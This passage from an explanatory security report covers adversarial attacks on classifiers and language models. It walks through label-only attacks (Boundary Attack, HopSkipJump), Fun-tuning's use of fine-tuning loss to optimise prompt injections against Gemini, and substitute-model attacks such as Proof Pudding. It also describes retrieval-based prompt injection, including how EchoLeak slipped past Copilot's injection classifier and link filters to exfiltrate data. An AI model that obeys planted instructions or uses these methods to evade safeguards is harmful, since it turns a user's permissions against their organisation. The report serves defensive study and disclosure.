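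The insurer from the first section might pay claims automatically up to a secret limit between £0 and £1,024. A fraudster claims £512 and gets the money the same day, so the limit is at least £512. A claim for £768 goes to a human reviewer, so the limit is below £768. The next claim is for £640. After ten claims, the fraudster knows the limit to within a pound.

This method, called binary search, finds one point where the label changes, even if the label changes several times along the line. It needs consistent answers, since one wrong answer sends the search into the wrong half. *PopSkipJump*, discussed below, deals with models whose answers are partly random.

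Finding the limit on a claim is easy because only one number matters. A picture has many thousands of values, and a binary search finds the boundary in only one direction. The picture it finds may look nothing like the original, even when a much smaller change in another direction would also have changed the label.

### Following the boundary

Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017), in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, introduced a simple way to search for that smaller change, called the Boundary Attack:

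1. Start with any picture that gets a wrong label, such as random noise.
2. Take a small random step sideways, which keeps the picture at the same distance from the original.
3. If the label is still wrong, take a small step towards the original.
4. If the label is still wrong after that, keep the new picture. Otherwise discard it and go back to the last one that worked.
5. Repeat from step 2 until even tiny steps towards the original restore the correct label.

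The attack adjusts its step size as it goes. The boundary looks nearly flat close up, so about half of the sideways steps should land on inputs that the model still mislabels. If far fewer do, the steps are too long for the boundary to look flat, and the attack shortens them.

The Boundary Attack's final pictures were about as close to the originals as those from the best white-box attacks of the time, but it needed far more computation. On a common ImageNet classifier, it took about 1.2 million queries per picture, while DeepFool, a white-box attack, took 7 predictions and 37 gradient calculations. The difference is smaller for an attacker who only needs a picture that looks right to people. In one example, after about 10,000 queries, the picture was clearly a cat to people but the model labelled it a Dalmatian.

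Brendel and colleagues also attacked two of Clarifai's live models, one that recognised brands and one that recognised celebrities. The service returned confidence scores, but the attack used only the names. It changed the label on the pictures shown in the paper. These models were harder to fool than the ImageNet ones, and some of the altered pictures had visible noise.

One of their results suggests that hiding information does not necessarily protect a model. Defensive distillation, a training method, had appeared to stop attacks based on gradients, but it only made the gradients too small to use. The fast gradient sign method failed completely on two models trained this way. The Boundary Attack succeeded on both, though it needed slightly larger changes to handwritten digits and somewhat larger changes to small colour pictures than it did without distillation.

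The Boundary Attack wastes many queries because it discards every failed step. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, use the failures as well. Each round of their attack has three parts:

1. *Find the boundary.* The attack runs a binary search on the line between the current picture, which has a wrong label, and the original.
2. *Estimate the gradient.* From the point it has found, the attack tries many tiny random nudges and records +1 if the label is wrong and −1 if it is right.
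3. *Step.* The attack moves the picture in the estimated direction, further into the region of wrong labels. If the step overshoots and the label is right again, it halves the step until the label is wrong.

The next round's binary search pulls the picture back towards the original, usually to a closer point than before. In its basic form, the estimate in the second part is:

estimated direction = (1/B) × Σ aᵢ × uᵢ, summed over i = 1 to B

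Here uᵢ is a random direction, aᵢ is the +1 or −1 that the attack recorded for it, and B is the number of nudges. The formula is the same as the earlier one, except that a yes-or-no answer replaces the difference in scores. If brightening a pixel tends to produce the wrong label, the +1 answers mostly come with a brighter pixel and the −1 answers with a darker one, so that pixel gets a positive entry. The method depends on being at the boundary, because anywhere else nearly all the nudges get the same answer and the attacker learns almost nothing.

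Chen and colleagues compared this attack with the Boundary Attack on ImageNet pictures by measuring the median distance from the original. They gave a formula for converting distances into an average change per colour value on the usual scale from 0 to 255. The table uses that scale.

| Attack | Goal | After 1,000 queries | After 5,000 | After 20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary Attack | any wrong label | 24.2 | 21.0 | 1.8 |
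| HopSkipJump | any wrong label | 6.4 | 1.5 | 0.6 |
| Boundary Attack | one chosen wrong label | 57.5 | 54.5 | 26.9 |
| HopSkipJump | one chosen wrong label | 47.3 | 25.5 | 7.2 |

With 5,000 queries, HopSkipJump got closer to the original than the Boundary Attack did with 20,000. The table also shows that getting one particular label out of 1,000 is much harder than getting any wrong label. Most security filters have only two labels, "harmful" and "harmless", so an attacker who avoids "harmful" automatically gets "harmless". The figures for any wrong label are therefore probably the better guide to evasion, at least for pictures.

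### Ranking candidate injections

Words and program bytes can't be changed by tiny amounts such as 0.01, but an attacker can try many edits and keep those that move the model's score in their favour. Ilyas and colleagues describe a 2016 attack by Xu and colleagues on detectors of malicious PDF files. The attack started with a malicious file and evolved altered versions of it until the detector classified one as harmless even though it still did its damage.

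The same approach works on language models if the attacker can find something to use as a score. Suppose the attacker plants an instruction in a document to make an assistant give a certain reply. The assistant's replies are a poor guide because most early attempts fail, and a near miss can look the same as a hopeless attempt.

Token probabilities reveal the difference. A language model writes its reply in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives every possible next token a probability. The probability of a whole reply of m tokens is

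p₁ × p₂ × … × pₘ

where each p is the probability of that token given the prompt and the tokens before it. Researchers usually work with the loss, which is −(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₘ). A lower loss means a more likely reply.

Suppose an attacker wants a three-token reply. With one candidate injection, the tokens have probabilities of 0.01, 0.5 and 0.8, so the chance of getting the whole reply is 0.4%. Another candidate raises the first probability to 0.03, which raises the chance to 1.2%. An attacker who tried each candidate a few times would probably see only failures, but one who could see the probabilities would know that the second is three times as likely to work and would try to improve it further.

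Some providers have made these attacks harder by limiting the token probabilities they return. *Fun-tuning* (Labunets, Pandya and colleagues, 2025) reports that some still return the probability of every token, while OpenAI returns only the top 20 and others return none. A short list hinders attackers because the token they want is usually too unlikely to be on it, just as "dog" was missing from the labels for the skiers.

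### Fun-tuning

Labunets and colleagues found a similar signal in a different part of Google's service. Several providers let customers fine-tune a model, which means training it further on their own examples, each pairing a prompt with the desired reply. The service reports the training loss, a measure of how far the model is from giving that reply. Customers need this number to see whether the training is working.

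The researchers submitted training examples that paired each candidate injection, as the prompt, with the attacker's desired reply. They set the training to change the model as little as possible, so the reported loss reflected the original model. They could then use the loss to rank the candidates without seeing any token probabilities.

The training loss appeared to be the true loss plus an amount that varied with the prompt, which made it less reliable for comparing prompts. When the researchers tested it on sets of ten slightly different prompts, the prompt with the lowest training loss was usually among the best few by token probability, but not always the best. The service also returned the losses in shuffled order. It shuffled every batch of a given size the same way, and the researchers worked out most of the order.

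The main test used 40 indirect prompt injections from PurpleLlama, a public set of security tests from Meta. Each was an instruction written by a person and hidden in material such as a web page or code. The attack left each instruction unchanged and searched for strings of tokens to put before and after it. Each search used 90 fine-tuning jobs, with 1,000 candidates in each. Another language model, GPT-4o, judged the results and counted an attack as failed if Gemini mentioned the instruction to the user, even if Gemini had followed it.

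| | Gemini 1.0 Pro | Gemini 1.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Original injections | 42.5% | 27.5% |
| Search guided by random numbers | 61.3% | 43.8% |
| Search guided by training loss | 82.0% | 65.3% |
| Time per injection, with training loss | 15 hours | 60 hours |

The middle row is a control in which random numbers replaced the losses. It did surprisingly well, probably in part because the researchers counted the best result from each search, which gave even an unguided search many chances to find a string that worked. The fairest measure of what the training loss contributed is therefore the gap between the last two success rates, about 21 percentage points for each model.

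Success also depended on the task. Injections meant to send the user to a fake password-reset page worked only about 20% of the time on Gemini 1.0 Pro and 10% on 1.5 Flash. Injections meant to mislead the model about what a piece of code does worked 80% of the time on 1.0 Pro and 40% on 1.5 Flash. In every other category, the rate was above 60% for both models.

The attacks cost less than $10 in total because Google did not charge for fine-tuning at the time. The attacker could do the whole search from an ordinary developer account with access to the same model, as with the bank's assistant in the first section.

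Google's own tests had suggested that this kind of search was much less of a threat. Its report on Gemini 1.5, cited by Labunets and colleagues, gives success rates of only 0 to 9%, even with 15 million queries and internal access. But Google was looking for a single string that would extract sensitive information in many situations, while Fun-tuning searched for a new string for each injection, which is easier and may be enough for an attacker with one victim in mind.

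The researchers told Google about the attack in November 2024, and Google restricted the service in early April 2025. It raised the minimum for the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the model, so that customers could no longer train a model while leaving it almost unchanged. It also required batches of at least four examples, so that customers could no longer match each loss to a single candidate. Labunets and colleagues report no attack on the restricted service. OpenAI had raised its own minimum learning rate around January 2025, for reasons the researchers did not know.

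### Returning less information

The results on ImageNet give an idea of how much more money and time an attacker needs when scores are hidden. The table's money column uses a price of $2.40 per 1,000 queries, which Ilyas and colleagues quote for one of Clarifai's services in 2018. The time column uses a limit of 1,800 requests a minute, which Chen and colleagues give for Google Cloud Vision in 2019.

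| What the classifier returns | Success rate | Median queries | Cost | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every label's score | 99.2% | 11,550 | $28 | 6 minutes |
| Top label and its score | 93.6% | 49,624 | $119 | 28 minutes |
| Top label only | 90% | 2.7 million | $6,480 | 25 hours |

Hiding every score made the attack about 230 times as expensive. That would deter anyone hoping to gain a few hundred dollars, but not someone planning a large payment fraud. The extra queries also give the defender more chances to notice the attack.

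The number of queries an attack needs depends on the attacker's method as well as on the defence, and methods have improved. For the label-only attack in the table, Ilyas and colleagues replaced each missing score with a count. They sent 50 copies of the picture with slight random noise and counted how many kept the label they wanted. These extra queries account for nearly all of the jump in the last row. A year later, HopSkipJump needed 20,000 queries to give pictures a chosen wrong label, and the median picture's largest change was 9.1% of the range. That is above the table's 5% limit, and the classifier was different, but the attack took less than a hundredth of the queries.

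More recent work has cut the number of queries further. *ADBA* (2024) compares two directions by testing both at about the same distance and seeing which one changes the label, which takes fewer queries than locating the boundary exactly in each. The paper reports that the attack clearly outperforms four leading label-only attacks on six ImageNet models. Hiding a model's scores therefore protects it less than it did in 2018, even if the model hasn't changed.

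Rounding the scores is a milder version of the same defence. Suppose a small change to the input moves a score from 0.9712 to 0.9716. A service that rounds to two decimals returns 0.97 both times, so the attacker learns nothing. The attacker can make larger changes, but this makes the estimated gradient less accurate. They can also treat the point where 0.97 becomes 0.98 as a boundary and find it by binary search. A label is a score rounded until only the category is left, so an attack that needs only labels also works with rounded scores. Rounding therefore can't force the attacker to make more queries than hiding the scores altogether would.

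A service could also add random noise to its answers. Brendel and colleagues thought randomness in the model would severely hamper attacks that use scores. An attacker can reduce the noise by repeating queries and averaging the answers, but halving it takes four times as many queries. *PopSkipJump* (2021) adapts HopSkipJump to classifiers that answer partly at random. Noise also harms the organisation, which might pay a claim one day and refuse the same claim the next.

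How much honest users lose when scores are withheld depends on who they are. An insurer can keep its fraud scores for its own staff and tell claimants only whether it will pay, and the claimants lose very little. A company that sells a classifier to other businesses cannot withhold scores as easily, because its customers need them to choose their own thresholds and to decide which cases a person should check. Developers similarly use token probabilities to estimate a language model's confidence in an answer.

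The conflict is even greater for fine-tuning. Labunets and colleagues note that the best learning rate depends on the size of the customer's data, and that a low rate often makes training more stable. A high minimum would therefore deprive honest developers of a useful option. Shuffling the losses differently for every job would inconvenience developers less, but an attacker could still submit candidates one at a time, though this would take longer. The researchers also doubt that scanning the training data would be enough, since attackers can disguise its contents.

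Fun-tuning also shows that hiding scores can fail because the same information can be available elsewhere. The Gemini service that the researchers attacked did not return token probabilities, but its training loss gave much of the same information. The Cylance researchers likewise found useful scores in the product's logs. Providers have to check everywhere a customer could see a number derived from the model's scores.

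Even a provider that finds them all can rarely hide the decision itself. An attacker can see whether a message arrives, and an insurer can't conceal from claimants whether it has paid them. The insurer can delay its payments, however. If it paid all its small claims once a month, a fraudster who needed each answer before choosing the next amount would take ten months to find the £1,024 limit to within a pound. But honest claimants would also wait up to a month for their money, and a fraudster who filed many claims of different sizes at once could still learn the limit from one round of payments.

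## Building a substitute for a model that cannot be opened

The attacks in the previous section use thousands of queries to find one harmful input and start again for the next. An attacker can instead use the queries to train a substitute model on harmless inputs labelled with the target's answers. The attacker then runs gradient attacks on the substitute in private and sends the target only the finished input, so the target's logs do not record the search for it.

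The attack works only if an input built using the substitute also works on the target model, and the attacker can't be sure of that in advance. Much of the research on substitutes is about how often this transfer happens and why.

### Training the substitute

Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, gave what they describe as the first practical demonstration. They assumed an attacker who sees only labels, knows nothing about the target's design and has no large collection of training data. Their main example was a classifier of handwritten digits, which takes grey pictures of 28 by 28 pixels with brightnesses from 0 to 1. The attacker trains the substitute in five steps:

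1. *Collect.* The attacker gathers a small starting set, such as ten pictures of each digit.
2. *Choose a design.* The attacker picks a type of model that suits the task, which for pictures usually means a neural network that looks for small local patterns.
3. *Label.* The attacker sends the pictures to the target and records the labels.
4. *Train.* The attacker trains the substitute on the labelled pictures.
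5. *Extend.* The attacker makes a new picture from each existing one, adds the new pictures to the set and returns to step 3.

The difficulty is in step 5. The researchers first tried random noise as new inputs, but substitutes trained this way did not learn to imitate the target, probably because noise looks nothing like a digit. They then used the half-trained substitute to choose the new inputs:

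new x = x + λ × sign(gradient at x of the substitute's score for the label the target gave x)

Here λ is a step size, which they set to 0.1. If a picture had only three pixels, with brightnesses of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9, and the signs were +, − and +, the new picture would have brightnesses of 0.3, 0.4 and 1.0. The formula looks like the fast gradient sign method, but the new picture is meant for training the substitute, not for fooling a model. It lies in a direction in which the substitute's score changes quickly, and the substitute needs more examples there to match the target.

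Each round doubles the set, so an attacker who starts with n pictures has made n × 2^ρ queries after ρ rounds. Starting with 100 pictures leads to 6,400 queries after six rounds. To save queries, the attacker can stop doubling after three rounds, when the count is 800, and extend only 400 randomly chosen pictures in each later round. Six rounds then take 800 + 3 × 400 = 2,000 queries. The researchers also found that the substitute imitated the target better if they reversed the direction of the step every few rounds. They think this is because pictures pushed the same way too often reach the limits of brightness.

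### The attacks on MetaMind, Amazon and Google

Papernot and colleagues tested the method on three commercial services that trained models for their customers. They uploaded a standard collection of digits, let each service train a classifier on it, and attacked the classifier using only the labels it returned. The models therefore belonged to the researchers' own accounts, but the services did not reveal how the models worked.

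The classifier from MetaMind, an online service for training neural networks, labelled 94.97% of ordinary digits correctly. The researchers built one substitute from 150 pictures in the collection's test set and another from 100 digits they drew on a laptop's trackpad. After six rounds, the first substitute labelled 81.20% of the test pictures correctly and the second labelled 67.00%. They then altered 10,000 pictures with the fast gradient sign method, changing each pixel by up to 0.3. MetaMind's classifier mislabelled 84.24% of the pictures made with the first substitute and 78.72% of those made with the second.

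The second substitute got a third of the digits wrong and was still nearly as useful to the attacker. In another test, on traffic signs, the least accurate of three substitutes produced examples that transferred at least as well as those from the other two.

For Amazon and Google, the researchers compared a neural network with a logistic regression (a linear model that converts its score to a probability) as the substitute. The table shows how often each service's classifier mislabelled the altered pictures. The middle row gives the results with both refinements described above.

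| Queries | Amazon, neural network | Amazon, logistic regression | Google, neural network | Google, logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 87.44% | 96.19% | 84.50% | 88.94% |
| 2,000 | 95.68% | 95.83% | 91.57% | 97.72% |
| 6,400 | 96.78% | 96.43% | 97.17% | 92.05% |

With 800 queries, the attacker could alter 10,000 pictures, which is less than a tenth of a query per picture. HopSkipJump needs thousands of queries per picture. But the comparison is unfair to HopSkipJump, which made much smaller changes to much more complicated pictures. A limit of 0.3 is about ten times the limit used for CIFAR-10 in the adversarial training results above. When the researchers attacked their own digit classifier, raising the limit from 0.25 to 0.5 increased the share of examples that transferred from 22.35% to 85.22%.

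These results are old, and the rates are weak evidence about commercial classifiers in 2026. Amazon's classifier was itself a logistic regression, which helps to explain why such a simple substitute did so well against it.

The researchers also found that a defended model can be easier to fool for an outsider with a substitute than for someone who holds the model, and this finding has held up better. They trained a digit classifier to resist changes of up to 0.15 and then attacked it with changes of 0.4. The fast gradient sign method fooled it 43.29% of the time when they used the classifier's own gradient, and 71.25% of the time when they used a substitute's. The training had made the classifier's gradient misleading without making the classifier much harder to fool, an effect the researchers call gradient masking, while the substitute's gradient was still useful. When they trained the classifier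 against changes of 0.3 instead, changes of that size rarely fooled it with either gradient (0.91% and 1.31%). A company that tests its model only with a simple attack using the model's own gradient may therefore think it safer than it is.

### Why an attack on one model works on another

The linear model from earlier, whose score fell by 5 when all 1,000 features moved the right way, shows how similar a substitute has to be. Suppose the attacker takes the directions from a substitute whose weights have the same sign as the target's for a share q of the features. If the substitute is equally likely to be right about large and small weights, the correct moves lower the score by 5q and the wrong ones raise it by 5(1 − q). The score falls by

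5q − 5(1 − q) = 5 × (2q − 1)

A substitute that is right half the time doesn't lower the score. One that is right 75% of the time lowers it by 2.5, which cuts the estimated probability that the input is harmful from 92% to 50%. If the attacker doubles the size of every change, a substitute that is right 62.5% of the time has the same effect. This is one reason why larger changes transfer better and an inaccurate substitute can still be useful.

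Papernot and colleagues found that, for every substitute they tested, the signs of its gradient matched the target's far more often than they would by chance. The agreement was strongest near the centre of the picture, where the digit is. Substitutes that agreed less with the target produced adversarial examples that transferred less.

Researchers disagree about why separately trained models behave similarly. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy proposed in 2015 that neural networks behave almost like linear models, and that networks trained for the same task end up resembling the same linear model. The networks' gradients would then point in similar directions.

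Andrew Ilyas, Shibani Santurkar and colleagues offered a different account in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019). They argued that pictures contain faint patterns that people don't notice but that do help predict the label. A model trained for accuracy uses any pattern that helps, and a small change to the picture can reverse a faint pattern. Two models trained on similar data learn many of the same patterns, so the same change fools both.

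Ilyas and colleagues ran their main experiment on the small pictures of CIFAR-10. They paired each category with a wrong one, such as cats with "deer". They then altered each training picture slightly so that a model mistook it for the wrong category, and gave it that category as its label. To a person, all the labels in the new collection were wrong. A new model trained only on this collection still labelled 43.7% of ordinary, unaltered pictures correctly, when guessing would give 10%. It could only have learned what a deer looks like from the slight changes, so those changes must have contained real information about deer. Ilyas and colleagues also found that the model designs that learned most from such pictures were also fooled most often by adversarial examples transferred from another model.

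Preetum Nakkiran replied in 2019 with adversarial examples that did not transfer and from which a new model learned nothing useful. Some adversarial examples therefore exploit quirks of a single model. This is compatible with the account of Ilyas and colleagues, because they did not claim that every adversarial example works through shared patterns, but their account explains only the examples that transfer.

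In 2017, Florian Tramèr and colleagues found that two models' decision boundaries tend to be closer to each other than to a typical input, so a change large enough to cross one usually crosses the other. This does not explain why the boundaries are so close. They also showed that transfer is not inevitable, by constructing a task on which different models were all easy to fool but adversarial examples did not transfer between them.

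If attacks transferred mostly because of quirks in individual models, a company could protect itself by training its own model with an unusual design. If they transfer mostly because of patterns in the data, any accurate model will tend to learn those patterns, and a company that stops its model from using them will lose some accuracy. The experiment with the wrong labels is good evidence for the second explanation, at least for pictures, and the accuracy that models lose in adversarial training also fits it.

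### When transfer fails

Transfer is less reliable between different types of model. In *Transferability in Machine Learning*, Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016) altered pictures of digits to fool each of five types of model, then tried them on the other types. Decision trees, which classify by a series of yes-or-no tests, mislabelled between 47.20% and 89.29% of the pictures, depending on which type of model they were made to fool, while a neural network mislabelled between 0.82% and 38.27%. The lowest rates may partly reflect the attack on decision trees, which changed the pictures much less than the other attacks. Five different models voting together still mislabelled up to 44.14%.

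Making the second model give one particular wrong label is also much harder. Yanpei Liu and colleagues reported in 2017 that on ImageNet, examples meant to cause any wrong label transferred easily, but the second model almost never gave a label the attacker had chosen. Any wrong label only requires moving the input out of the correct label's region, while a chosen label requires moving it into that label's region, and models may differ more in which regions lie next to each other. Liu and colleagues had more success when they made each example fool several substitutes at once.

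This does little to protect a mail filter with two labels. It is more of an obstacle, though not an insurmountable one, to someone who wants a face-recognition system to identify them as a particular person. MITRE ATLAS describes a team that attacked a commercial face-identification service. The team queried the service to learn which people it could identify, built a substitute model from public data, used the substitute to design a pattern, and printed it. With the printed pattern in view, the service made the misidentifications the team wanted.

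Attacks on language models are usually targeted too, because the attacker wants a particular reply or action out of an enormous number of possible ones. In 2023 Andy Zou and colleagues used openly available models to search for strings of text that would make a model comply with harmful requests. The strings worked about 66% of the time on Google's PaLM 2 but only about 2% on Anthropic's Claude 2. In 2024 Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues tested more than 40 open models that accept both pictures and text. A picture designed to make one of them comply with harmful requests rarely worked on another unless the two models were nearly identical.

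Companies have since replaced the commercial models in these tests, so the rates are not a guide to the assistants in use in 2026. The rates do suggest that an attacker needs either a substitute that closely resembles the target or some way to measure progress on the target. Fun-tuning measured progress on the target using the training loss that Google reported for its own models.

### Proof Pudding

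The best-known substitute attack on a commercial security product is Proof Pudding, which targeted Proofpoint's service for checking an organisation's incoming mail. Will Pearce and Nick Landers, whom MITRE ATLAS lists as researchers at Silent Break Security, noticed that the service wrote its model's scores into each email's headers, the technical lines that mail programs normally hide. They presented the attack at the DerbyCon security conference in September 2019. In *Proofpoint Functional Extraction*, Pearce and Landers (2019) describe their published code as a tool for stealing scored datasets and building a "copy-cat model".

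Outsiders do not normally see the headers of mail delivered to someone else, but Proofpoint's *Response to CVE-2019-20634* (2020) explains how they could get the scores. If someone wrote to a nonexistent address, Proofpoint's product could score the message and pass it to the customer's mail server. That server would then return a bounce message, a notice that delivery had failed, with the scores still in the headers.

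According to MITRE ATLAS, the researchers then sent many emails through the system and collected the scores from the headers. They chose one score that correlated with the product's scores for spam and phishing. It generally ran from 1 to 999, with higher numbers for safer messages. They trained a small neural network to predict this score from the words in each email, ignoring word order. They then searched this copy of the scoring system for words that raised or lowered the score, and used what they learned to write malicious emails that the real product scored favourably.

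Graham-Cumming did something similar with his second filter in 2004, but his web bug gave him only a yes or no for each message. Pearce and Landers got a number for each message on a scale of about a thousand, and they did not need anyone to open the mail.

The flaw received an entry in CVE, the public list of known software flaws, on 30 March 2020. The entry, which OpenCVE (2020) reproduces, covers versions of the product up to 8 September 2019.

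Proofpoint did not deny that the researchers had copied the score, but it disputed how much this helped an attacker. It said the copied engine, MLX, was used only to detect spam, not to block viruses or malware, and that its score was an interim result the product did not use directly to block spam. The vast majority of customers also ran a second engine, which updated its scoring in real time and separately for each recipient, so a copy trained on a batch of old scores would not match it. Proofpoint also said it updated its spam rules every five minutes. It rated the flaw 3.7 out of 10, a low severity.

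The second engine is the strongest of these points, because an email that passes one engine may still fail the other. The other points are weaker. An interim score can still guide an attacker if it tends to rise and fall with the final one, which is why the researchers chose theirs. Frequent updates to the rules don't necessarily change how much each word counts. The severity rating covers only the leak of the scores, not any malicious email that arrives because of it, since it counts a small loss of confidentiality and no loss of integrity. It also lists the attack code as functional and the flaw as confirmed.

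The dispute is hard to settle without knowing how often the emails got through. MITRE ATLAS records that the researchers bypassed the live system but gives no success rate. It classes the case as an exercise, meaning a test by researchers rather than a criminal attack.

Proofpoint advised customers to reject mail to addresses that don't exist, which stops the bounce messages. It also said they could remove the scores from the headers without making the product less effective. Most of the ways to hide scores described in the previous section would have disadvantaged honest users, but removing them here would mainly affect customers who used the scores in other mail systems.

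Researchers have also used a substitute against a malware detector. In a case that MITRE ATLAS describes, Kaspersky's antivirus product measured each file on the user's computer and sent the measurements to a model on Kaspersky's servers. The researchers could not open that model, but they could take apart the software that made the measurements and learn what the model took as input. They scanned a collection of files with the product to label them, trained a substitute on the labelled files, and altered malware to get past the substitute. Most of the altered files also got past the real product.

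### Copying a language model's abilities

Someone who queries a model to copy it may want its abilities rather than a way to attack it. Developers often train one model on another's answers, which is called distillation, and many use it to make cheaper versions of their own models. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accuses three Chinese AI companies of distilling Claude without permission, using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges.

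The Hacker News' *Anthropic Says Chinese AI Firms Used 16 Million Claude Queries to Copy* (2026) reports that Anthropic attributed over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. The companies reached Claude through resellers that spread the traffic over many accounts and replaced any that Anthropic banned. One reseller ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the copying requests with those of other customers. Papernot and colleagues pointed out in 2016 that attackers could make their queries hard to detect by dividing them among many users.

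Later accusations went further. ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026), a summary of a September press report, attributes 151 million exchanges to a single Alibaba operation. The same month, the US security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI published *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). The agencies name six companies and say they have copied from Google's Gemini, OpenAI's GPT and xAI's Grok, as well as Claude, since at least late 2024. Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses, and it attributed the February campaigns using its own records, such as network addresses and request details.

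A substitute built for an attack can be less accurate than a copy meant to reproduce a model's abilities. The substitute used against MetaMind was wrong a third of the time and was still good enough, whereas a coding assistant with that error rate would be worth little to a company that wanted to sell it. The substitute also takes fewer queries to build. The smallest digit substitutes took 800, compared with more than 13 million for the MiniMax campaign, although the tasks are so different that this is only a rough comparison.

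Recovering a model's exact parameters is a separate aim. Papernot and colleagues cite an earlier attack that took 108,200 queries to recover the 2,225 parameters of a small neural network. They could train substitutes with more than 100,000 parameters using 2,000 queries because the substitutes only had to behave like the target.

A single copy of a model can both do the original's job and help an attacker design inputs that fool the original. MITRE ATLAS describes how researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, copied machine translation services in 2020 by training a model on the services' own translations. The copy translated nearly as well as the commercial systems. The researchers then used it to design sentences that made Google Translate and Systran change particular words, produce vulgar text or leave out whole sentences. Zou and colleagues may have seen a similar effect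 in 2023. One of the open models they used, Vicuna, had learned from ChatGPT's replies, and they suggested that this might be why their attack strings worked so well on OpenAI's models.

The 2026 accusations don't provide evidence of this kind. Anthropic says the February campaigns were meant to improve the companies' own models, and the US agencies describe copying as the core of the companies' development strategy. Anthropic does warn that governments could use the copies directly in attacks, for example in cyber operations, after the safeguards have been lost, but that is different from using a copy to find inputs that fool Claude.

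The copies might still be useful as substitutes. Moonshot AI and MiniMax concentrated on coding and tool use, the same abilities an attacker would exploit in an organisation's assistant. If a company published a model trained on those exchanges, anyone could compute its gradients and look for planted instructions that also work on Claude. It is not known whether such instructions would transfer, and results for language models so far are mixed.

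## Harmful instructions in what an organisation's models read

A few ordinary sentences in an email, a web page or a file can be enough to turn an assistant against its organisation if the assistant reads them. The attacker may not need a substitute model or a long search.

### One stream of text

Older software can keep commands separate from data. When a website looks up a customer, it can send the database a command with a blank for the customer's name and send the name separately. The database interprets the command before it fills in the name, so a name that looks like a command isn't run as one. Websites that put the name directly into the command were open to an attack called SQL injection, which prompt injection is named after.

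A language model has no such blank. The software around it joins the operator's instructions, the user's request and any documents into a single sequence of tokens, t₁ to tₙ. The model then calculates the probability of each possible next token, given everything before it:

P(next token | t₁, t₂, …, tₙ)

Any token in the sequence can change that probability, and nothing in the calculation limits which tokens can act as instructions. Developers put markers between the parts and train the model to prioritise instructions from the operator and the user. But the markers are tokens too, and the training only makes the model less likely to follow an instruction in a document. The security researcher Johann Rehberger, quoted in Help Net Security's *"Context bombs" can frustrate AI-driven attacks, researchers found* (2026), says that untrusted data influences the output of any system that includes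 it in a query.

Training a model to ignore every instruction in a document would make it much less useful. An employee may ask an assistant to fill in a form according to the notes at the top, or to handle a customer's emailed request. Whether the assistant should follow an instruction depends on who wrote it and what the user wanted, and the assistant may not be able to tell either from the text alone.

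### From an email to an employee's permissions

Suppose a claims handler at the insurer from the first section asks the assistant what is outstanding on the Patel claim. The handler's mail and files are far too long to fit in a prompt, so the system first retrieves a few relevant passages. It has already turned every passage into a list of numbers, arranged so that passages on similar subjects get similar lists. It does the same with the question, q, and compares it with each passage, c:

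similarity = (q₁c₁ + q₂c₂ + … + qₖcₖ) / (length of q × length of c)

In a toy version with two numbers per list, the question is (0.8, 0.6) and the insurer's own note on the claim is (1, 0). All the lists are vectors of length 1, so the similarity of two lists is their dot product, which is 0.8 for the question and the note. An email from an attacker who has guessed the question might be (0.6, 0.8). Its similarity to the question is 0.96, so the system ranks it above the insurer's note.

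An attacker who can't guess the question can cover many subjects. Techworm describes "RAG spraying" (RAG is retrieval-augmented generation, which adds retrieved passages to a prompt). The attacker sends several emails, or one long email that the system will break into chunks, and writes each email or chunk to match a likely question. If each of 20 passages had an independent 5% chance of matching something the handler asked that day, there would be a 64% chance of at least one match.

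The whole attack then has four stages:

1. *Plant.* The attacker emails the handler a passage about outstanding claims that contains an instruction to the assistant.
2. *Retrieve.* The handler asks about the Patel claim, and the system puts the attacker's passage in the prompt next to the insurer's own notes.
3. *Follow.* The assistant treats the instruction as part of its task.
4. *Act.* The assistant opens another customer's file and sends it to the attacker.

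The attacker has no access to that file, but the handler does. The assistant works with the handler's permissions, so the file system grants its request. Norm Hardy, a computer scientist, described this kind of problem in 1988 as the "confused deputy", a program that misuses its own authority for someone who lacks it.

### EchoLeak

The best-documented attack of this kind on an office assistant is EchoLeak, which Aim Security's research team, Aim Labs, found in Microsoft 365 Copilot. United Nations University's *The Silent Threat Lurking in Microsoft 365 Copilot* explains that Copilot can draw on an organisation's emails, stored files and Teams conversations, so a single answer can combine a stranger's email with confidential documents. Reddy and Gujral's *EchoLeak* describes how one crafted email could get past several defences in turn and send data to an outsider.

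Microsoft ran a classifier to catch injected instructions. Aim Labs got past it by wording the instructions in its email as if they were meant for the human recipient and never mentioning an AI. When the user later asked Copilot about a related subject, the system retrieved the email, and Copilot followed the instructions to pick out the most sensitive information in its prompt and put it into a web address on the attacker's server. Opening that address would send the information to the attacker.

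Copilot normally filtered out links to outside sites from its answers, but the filter missed one way of writing them. A user would still have had to click a link, so Aim Labs made Copilot present the address as an image, which a browser loads automatically. The browser accepted images only from approved sites. Aim Labs sent the request through an approved Microsoft Teams service that fetched the outside address itself.

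Aim Labs called the attack "zero-click" because the victim did not have to open the email or click anything. The attack worked only if the victim asked Copilot something that made it retrieve the email.

Aim Labs reported the flaw to Microsoft in January 2025, and Microsoft finished the patch in May, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2025). Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers, so customers did not have to do anything. In its June 2025 advisory, Microsoft called the flaw "AI command injection" and said that it let an unauthorised attacker disclose information over a network. The Hacker News' *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction* (2025) gives its severity as 9.3 out of 10 and reports no evidence of malicious use. Microsoft also said that no attacker had reached user data, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft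 Copilot's own default configuration exposed users*. EchoLeak was therefore demonstrated successfully on a commercial product, but it has no known victims.

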